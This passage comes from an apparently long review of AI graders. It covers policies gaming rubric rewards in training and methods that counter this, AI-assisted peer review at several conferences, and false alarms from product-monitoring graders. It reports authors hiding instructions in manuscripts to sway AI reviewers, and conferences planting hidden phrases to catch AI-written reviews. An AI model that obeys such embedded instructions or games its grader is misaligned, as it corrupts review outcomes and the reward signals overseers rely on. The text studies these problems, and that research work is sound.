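The main limitation is that the researchers had to put the patterns into the policy. Without seeding, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never gamed the grader, so the study shows which loophole becomes most common once a policy produces several, but not how a policy starts producing them. A larger model might invent patterns that no one has listed. The method also doesn't cover wrong answers with convincing working, which fooled the graders in Zhou's experiments without a fixed phrase.

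Within those limits, the check needs only about 4,000 sample answers (roughly 5% of what a training run generates) and a test of how often the grader accepts each pattern.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Three recent methods are designed to make rubric rewards harder to game. They act at different stages, and their developers tested them on different tasks, so their gains are not directly comparable.

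The earliest intervention is to look for gaps in the rubric before the policy can find them. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a system, RubricArmor, that searches for answers like this one and repairs the rubric:

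1. An attacking model writes a complete answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the fault exists and is serious.
4. Another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the sound criteria are still intact.

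The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics by having a grader use them to choose the better of two answers. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original model-written rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric is not enough. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

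Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also did better than those trained with the originals, though by varying amounts. Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics and 33.6% after training with the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. GPT-4.1 judged these tests and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training reward, so the two may have shared some preferences.

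The researchers call their evidence on gaming indirect. They didn't measure how often the policies earned credit for criteria they had not met. Their best argument is that the policies also improved on difficult HealthBench questions, whose criteria were written by physicians and not used in training.

Each round takes several model calls for every prompt, but the developer runs the process only once, before training. For more than half of the rubrics, the process ends before the limit because the rubric stops changing.

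Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite plays every role except the grader's, so a fault it can't recognise will probably survive all the rounds. If the judge wrongly confirms a fault, the repair can add a requirement that nobody asked for. The attacker has instructions to write plausible, complete answers, so the system doesn't test for the empty patterns in the Columbia study.

### Hiding criteria during training

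Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, a different team from RubricArmor's, ignore random criteria at each training step, a method they call Rubric Dropout. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria so that the scores are comparable.

An answer that leads its group only because of one criterion often loses that lead, while an answer that is better on ten criteria usually keeps it. The researchers offer this as the intuition behind the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains why the method works.

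The 8-billion-parameter model had some of the larger gains, about 2 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones. The table shows the stronger grader's scores for the smaller models, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and questions | All criteria | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
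| 1.7 billion parameters, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Almost all of these figures come from single training runs. The researchers repeated only the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden, and the repeat scored 23.1%, no better than training on every criterion. The two runs had identical set-ups but differed by three points, which is more than several of the reported gains and a reason for caution. The science results are more convincing because hiding criteria helped at every model size and with both amounts hidden.

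The method adds almost no computation, because the grader already judges all the criteria in one call and the developer only has to leave some verdicts out of the sum. But hiding too many criteria does harm. With about 60% hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score fell slightly below its score under ordinary training.

Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, which lets a policy keep earning credit for it when one version is hidden. If a requirement appears in two criteria and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, so the requirement is hidden 50% of the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six of the team's comparisons. But the largest gain came from a comparison with the weak repeat run of ordinary dropout,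 and the first run of ordinary dropout had scored higher than either Block Dropout run.

Even when it works, Rubric Dropout slows gaming without stopping it. On science questions, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak when training was ordinary, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were hidden. At the end of training with hidden criteria, the training grader gave credit that the stronger grader denied on 34.7% of all criteria, compared with 43.4% under ordinary training. These figures count every such disagreement, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate counts only new ones. Some errors are to be expected, because hiding a criterion doesn't improve the grader's judgement of the others.

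### Checking extracted values by program

A third approach moves part of the judgement from the grader to a program. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to questions about images. If a question asks what time a clock shows, a language model extracts the time from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model is given neither the correct time nor the image, so it can't credit the policy with a time it copied or worked out itself. Commit-first judging, by contrast, depends on the grader solving the problem.

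A language-model grader still judges criteria that need interpretation, such as whether an explanation matches a reference in meaning. A program could check 61% of the criteria in the data the Huawei team used to train its grader. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so extra detail can't make up for a wrong answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Its average score was 73.5 before training and between 76.4 and 77.4 after ordinary training on final answers. With the new rewards, it was between 77.7 and 78.2, a gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary training. The new system also adds detailed rubrics and changes how scores are combined, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the program check.

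In a separate audit that isolated the check's effect, the researchers wrote 1,000 defective answers of four kinds and measured how often the grader gave them undeserved credit.

| Kind of answer | Full method | No program check | Correct values visible to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
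| Designed to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three versions. The program check modestly reduced false credit for every kind of defective answer. Yu and colleagues did not measure how these rates changed as a policy trained against the grader.

The method takes more preparation than Rubric Dropout. Several leading models each write a rubric for every question, and another step merges the rubrics. The team also trained its own grader on about 18,000 examples, because the untrained model applied only 72% of criteria correctly. Essays and medical advice contain fewer values that a program could compare.

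Extraction is now the weak point. When an answer discusses several values, including the correct one, but never chooses between them, the model may still report the correct value as the answer. With answers designed to fool the grader, false credit was 21.4% on the criteria that a program checked and 13.7% on those that the grader judged directly. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't mean that the program made grading worse. However, an exact comparison can't correct a value that the model has wrongly attributed to the policy.

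## Reports from graders in use

Researchers can catch a grader's mistakes by testing it on problems with known answers. Conferences and companies mostly use graders on work that nobody else has checked, so their reports seldom establish whether each verdict was right. The reports do show how graders perform on ordinary work, where serious faults may be rare, and how small error rates add up over thousands of cases. They also show how people respond to a grader, including by writing text meant to influence it.

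Peer review is the best-documented case, but human decisions are an unreliable standard for judging AI reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. As *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recounts, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer's agreement with the final decisions is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its criticisms.

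### AI reviews of every paper at AAAI-26

The largest deployment so far took place in late 2025 at AAAI-26, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

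The whole batch of AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could rate both kinds of review on a five-point scale. The table shows eight of the nine comparisons.

| Quality of the review | AI reviews' lead over human reviews, in points |
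|---|---|
| Finds technical errors in the paper | +0.67 |
| Raises points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy. Participants did prefer them for finding errors in papers, but they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain errors of their own. The survey measures only opinions, and nobody checked the individual criticisms.

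The 5,834 responses came from volunteers, and authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, their larger share lowers the human reviews' average. Authors may also resent human reviews for recommending rejection, something the AI reviews could not do. The preference for AI reviews was weaker among reviewers and committee members than among authors.

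Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

The organisers checked 1,356 citations from 100 AI reviews for invented references, a common worry about such reviews. An automated tool marked ten citations as doubtful or fake, but all ten works existed, and the only mistake was one wrong venue.

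The organisers also tested the system on papers with known faults. GPT-5.4 edited 120 papers from the previous year's conference to produce 783 versions, each with one planted fault. The review system identified 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for GPT-5 working from a single prompt. It caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The significance stage had found 53% of the significance faults, but the final review omitted some of its findings.

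Some of the planted faults were not worth catching. Two people inspected 35 of them and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should raise. For faults in presentation and significance, they agreed on only 6 of 14. A reviewer may have been right to ignore the others. The test also did not penalize invented faults, so it cannot show how many of a review's other criticisms were true.

AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. The AI reviews will again contain no ratings or recommendations, and people will make all the decisions.

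### How often the criticisms were right

The study of Nature-family papers provides more direct evidence. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own fields. On a composite of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference from the top-rated human.

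The AI reviewers nevertheless made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did. They did better on the composite because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Most of their mistakes came from misunderstanding a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or treating minor issues as serious. An editor who only wants useful suggestions might accept the extra incorrect criticisms, but an author has to answer them.

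The length of the reviews may also have affected the comparison. The researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. The AI reviewers could therefore leave out their weakest criticisms, and a human review whose criticisms were weaker on average could still contain more good ones.

*Sem-Detect* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written reviews, found an average of 0.32 false claims per human review and between 0.03 and 0.17 per AI review, depending on the model. However, a prompted language model counted the claims, and it may have missed errors that a specialist would notice. The study suggests that AI reviewers make fewer factual errors because they are more cautious and engage with papers more superficially.

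Newer models may have widened the AI reviewers' lead. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct.

King and Worthington also cite two studies that compared AI and human peer reviews and reached conflicting results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which reviews AI had written, and they scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measures, so their disagreement may be weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

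AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do, which is a further problem if conferences replace several humans with several AIs. In the Nature-family study, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned, so one AI review can add a good deal. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so a second AI review adds less. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found the same tendency in actual reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). AI reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did, both for the same paper and across different papers.

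### Feedback to human reviewers at ICLR 2025

A model can also comment on a human's review and leave the decisions to the reviewer. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial covering all 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers at ICLR 2025. The trial assigned about half of the reviews to receive private feedback an hour after submission, and reviewers could ignore it.

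The system consisted of five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two wrote suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones, and a fifth formatted the result. The suggestions addressed vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

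Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison is slightly unfair because the first figure leaves out reviews that the system judged already good enough. At least 22% of all reviews assigned to the feedback group changed (5,031 of 22,467), so the feedback still had a substantial effect.

Thakkar and colleagues then chose 100 revised reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Two AI researchers compared these with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They judged clarity and detail, not whether the criticisms were true. The 89% therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice, whereas reviewers across the whole trial adopted only about 18% of suggestions, according to another model's count.

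Other effects were small. Assignment to feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average and authors' replies 6% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial also provides little evidence about how well the system detects factual mistakes in reviews. The system seldom commented on reviewers' misunderstandings, because its instructions allowed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Automated tests blocked feedback that was unconstructive, repetitive or badly formatted, but did not check whether the feedback was correct.

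In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered authors a similar service, a Gemini-based assistant called PAT that commented on each section of a paper before submission. ICML reports that the comments helped authors fix gaps in theory and run new experiments, and quotes one author who found them deeper than a paid competitor's. Testimonials like this show that some of the advice was useful, but not how much was wrong.

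### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that some researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts on a public preprint server. Some instructions requested a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. The study rejects the defence that the text was a trap for reviewers who were breaking a ban on AI, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

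ICML learned of the practice after it had chosen the papers for its 2025 conference, and found a handful of cases among them. In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers called such instructions scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models to write reviews. They compared the instructions to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board but did not withdraw the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

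The episode shows that authors were already trying to influence AI reviewers before any major conference officially used them, but not whether the instructions affected any decision. Biswas and colleagues later withheld the exact prompts of the AAAI-26 system to make it harder for authors to target them.

### Undisclosed AI reviews

Meanwhile, some reviewers had begun to submit AI-written reviews as their own. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an estimate that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. The estimate comes from detection software, and nobody could directly measure the software's errors on these reviews. ICLR responded that reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for its output, and that the conference would penalise false or misleading claims.

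These reviews matter because they can include scores, unlike those in the AAAI pilot. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weaker papers. Ratings in fully AI-written reviews fell within a narrower range, which makes strong and weak papers harder to tell apart.

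ICML tried two policies in 2026. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing. To enforce the ban, the organisers put hidden instructions of their own into the submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how this worked:

1. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
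2. Text visible to a language model but not to an ordinary reader told the model to include both phrases in its review.
3. When a review from someone under the ban contained both phrases, a person checked it, in case the reviewer was only mentioning the hidden text.

The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001. The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the 506.

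The method misses many violations. It mostly catches people who give a model the whole file and paste its output into the form, and models do not always follow the hidden instructions. It identifies who used AI but does not measure how good the reviews were.

ICML also assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies at random. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports almost no difference in final decisions, paper scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy.

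This result concerns the policies and may understate the effects of AI itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. If the two groups worked in similar ways, their outcomes would probably be similar too.

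NeurIPS designed its own 2026 experiment to record what reviewers do with a model. For each paper, volunteers write their reviews without assistance, with an open-ended chatbot, or with a chatbot that offers more structured guidance. Software logs every exchange, and senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which condition each one came from.

NeurIPS also planted hidden instructions in papers in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer describes finding the text in a paper after converting the file to another format. He assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, but reversed his decision after finding hidden instructions in a second one. The organisers have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers.

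### False alarms at MagicSchool

Companies also use graders to monitor their own products, where the main difficulty can be the number of faults they report. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses graders to look for failures such as mishandled student safety, false claims and excessive praise. The graders run after the product has replied and send suspected failures to human analysts. Separate software moderates in real time.

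*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the analysts' work. Over six months, the graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined each failure and failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model could be wrong too, but disagreement on that scale made the reports hard to act on. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time tracing the drop to the grader rather than the product.

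The team then revised 21 graders in three ways:

- **Repeated runs.** Most graders now judge a reply up to three, four or five times, and report a failure only if every run finds one. The first pass ends the process, so most replies still need only about one call.
- **A different model for each task.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most judgements of tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 handles most checks of structure and mathematics.
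- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous, or to affect the response as a whole.

The rubric for excessive praise shows why the last change was necessary. The old version failed any reply with three or more phrases of strong praise close together, so it flagged warm feedback that also contained specific corrections. Under the new version, the number of phrases is only supporting evidence. To fail a reply, the grader must be able to quote the fault, and the fault must be unmistakable and dominate the reply.

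On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the changes had a large effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported by the 21 graders | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed as real | 24 | 43 |
| Share of reports that were right | 0.6% | 49% |

### Why rare failures produce so many false alarms

When failures are rare, a grader can misjudge very few replies and still be wrong in nearly all its reports. Suppose a product sends 100,000 replies, of which 10 contain a serious failure. A grader catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the sound replies, or about 1,000. Analysts receive about 1,009 reports, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are right. For half of the reports to be right, the grader could wrongly flag only 9 sound replies, or about 1 in 11,000.

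Requiring three runs to agree would solve the problem if the runs made mistakes independently. The chance of a false alarm on a sound reply would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and the grader would still catch about 7 of the 10 failures.

But repetition doesn't remove systematic errors. If half of the 1,000 false alarms come from a badly worded rubric that the model misapplies every time, 500 will remain and still far outnumber the 7 real failures, so it makes sense to change the rubric as well as repeat the grading. MagicSchool's results don't show how much each change contributed, because the team chose a different combination for each grader and did not test the changes separately.

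By the same arithmetic, the 49% may not hold for MagicSchool's real traffic. The researchers built the test set around unusual and difficult cases because serious failures are too rare in production to measure directly. If real failures were ten times rarer but the graders raised false alarms just as often, about 4 of every 49 reports would be right, or 9%. Ordinary replies may cause fewer false alarms than difficult test cases, so the actual figure could be higher or lower.

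The comparison has other weaknesses. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, which probably makes the final result look better than it is. It also audited the earlier reports partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The 21 graders are only the ones the team managed to improve enough. Five others, which check whether a reply follows all its instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases at best. Rohlfs and colleagues report those five separately.

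Most of the confirmed failures were also fairly simple. At least 30 of the 43 involved replies that were cut off or malformed. That leaves at most 13 across all the other graders, which is too few to judge how well the system finds subtler problems such as biased framing or poor teaching.

### Serious failures in synthetic tests

Softer rubrics and unanimous verdicts could make a grader miss real failures. MagicSchool therefore wrote 570 replies with deliberate, serious faults, and people confirmed that each one was unambiguous. The graders caught all of them after the changes, while the least sensitive grader had caught 73% before.

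The perfect score is a useful safeguard, but it covers only failures that are easy to recognise. Some of the models that wrote the cases also serve as graders, which may make the faults easier for them to spot. Each grader faced only 12 to 79 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, even for these easily recognised failures. Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure how many moderate failures now pass under the stricter standard.

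They consider this trade-off acceptable because the graders only advise people who improve the product, and they warn against using the same rule for real-time moderation. MagicSchool also records cases where the runs disagree, at a lower priority, so analysts can check them for missed failures.

A grader's performance can change considerably between constructed cases and real use. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested graders that look for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers set each grader's threshold on constructed notes and applied it to notes from actual use. The false-alarm rate rose 8.3-fold for one grader, 7.1-fold for another and by 50% for the third. The graders also detected more of the real omissions, so all three were stricter on the notes from actual use at the same thresholds.

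The third grader found omissions in 26 of 87 notes known to have them, or 30%, compared with 8% on the constructed notes. It also flagged 17 of 174 notes in which the researchers had found no omission. Some of those 17 flags may be correct, because the researchers did not search exhaustively for omissions.
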